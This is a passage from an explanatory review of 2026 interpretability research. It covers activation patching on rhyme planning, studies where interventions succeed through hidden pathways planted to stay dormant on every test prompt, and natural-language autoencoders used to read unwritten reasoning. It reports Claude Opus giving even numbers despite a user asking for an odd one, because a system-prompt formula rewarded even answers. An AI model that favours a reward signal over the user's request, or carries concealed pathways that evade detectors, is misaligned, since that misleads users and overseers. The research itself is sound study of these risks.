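Jacopin also copied the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, from a poem that was identical except for the word to rhyme with. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%, so it rules out a rate close to the 70% found in Claude. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, since all the models tested were far smaller than Claude.

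### Interventions that succeed by the wrong route

Even in Claude, the alternatives were single words a few tokens ahead. The sound of "grab it" is enough to suggest "habit", whereas getting 3% profit on the book problem takes a division, a subtraction and another division. So finding two candidate rhymes doesn't show that a model can hold two partly worked solutions.

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting hidden pathways in four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then disabled the pathways and checked whether the intervention still worked. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations,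 on tasks such as choosing between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the activations to change the answer, gave the worst results. On the pronoun task, for three of the four types of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. Measuring the distance from each altered activation to its nearest natural neighbours did not expose these cases, because on this task the interventions that worked through planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did.

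Results in unmodified models were more reassuring. Standard interventions, including copying whole activations as Ma and Rui did, relied on abnormal activity in at most 0.8% of successes. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions, about 30% of the search's successes on a verb-agreement task relied on abnormal activity.

The detector that produced these figures can miss many wrong-route successes. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of them when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of units was abnormal. Liu and Chen also did not test rhyming or pathways that run through attention, which carries the rhyme in Gemma.

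The "green" experiment is more prone to this problem than copying between two natural prompts, because it puts a feature from one poem into another where it does not fit. Suppression can also have this problem, since Lindsey and colleagues steered the "rabbit" features negatively, which can push them to values they never take on ordinary text. But the model still wrote a coherent line with the correct rhyme, and "habit" was already active before the suppression, so a wholly artificial pathway seems less likely in that experiment.

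### Translating activations into sentences

A transcoder can show only concepts for which it has learned a feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation $R(z)$. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

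$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always outputting the average activation $\bar h$ scores 0. The tools for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers repeated the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break contained "rabbit" many times, along with "That silly habit" as a possible continuation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that the steering may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

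A second case comes closer to a choice between options. A user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number. Before it answered, the descriptions mentioned both odd and even responses, without a commitment to either. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an earlier activation produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. This supports the claim that Opus used the reward information, but it does not test whether Opus was weighing the two answers, and the prompt had already raised both possibilities.

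The descriptions also contain false statements, including quotations that do not appear in the prompt. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that reconstruction checks only whether a description contains enough to regenerate the activation, not whether each claim in it is true. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another common objection, that such a tool may guess at the surrounding text instead of reporting what the activation contains.

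A 2026 test on mathematics looked for reasoning that models do not write down. Open models had to answer about 900 competition problems without writing any working, and the researchers generated a description of the last activation before each answer. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 27B gave 45 correct answers. The descriptions mentioned the answer in 84% of these cases but singled it out from other numbers in only 42%. Only 16% contained anything like a chain of reasoning.

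Gemma got the other 78 problems wrong. In 24% of these, the description mentioned the correct answer, which might mean that Gemma had considered it and then given another. For Llama 3.3 70B the figure was 10%. But the descriptions contained many stray numbers, and any mention of the correct answer counted. The activations also came from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, where the model may not yet have settled on an answer.

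The tools were too imprecise to track such details reliably. When the researchers changed only the price of a can of soup in one problem, the average activation across the versions reconstructed the activations better than any of the three tools did. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statement alone, the best of ten attempts scored as well on reconstruction as the real descriptions.

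In one of the clearest examples, the description suggested that Gemma had wrongly treated the problem as a search for the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes. That would explain its wrong answer. Editing the mistake out of the description and steering Gemma with the difference between the two versions produced the right answer, but vectors made in the same way from other problems also produced it 17% of the time. Even if the explanation is correct, it concerns only the route Gemma took.
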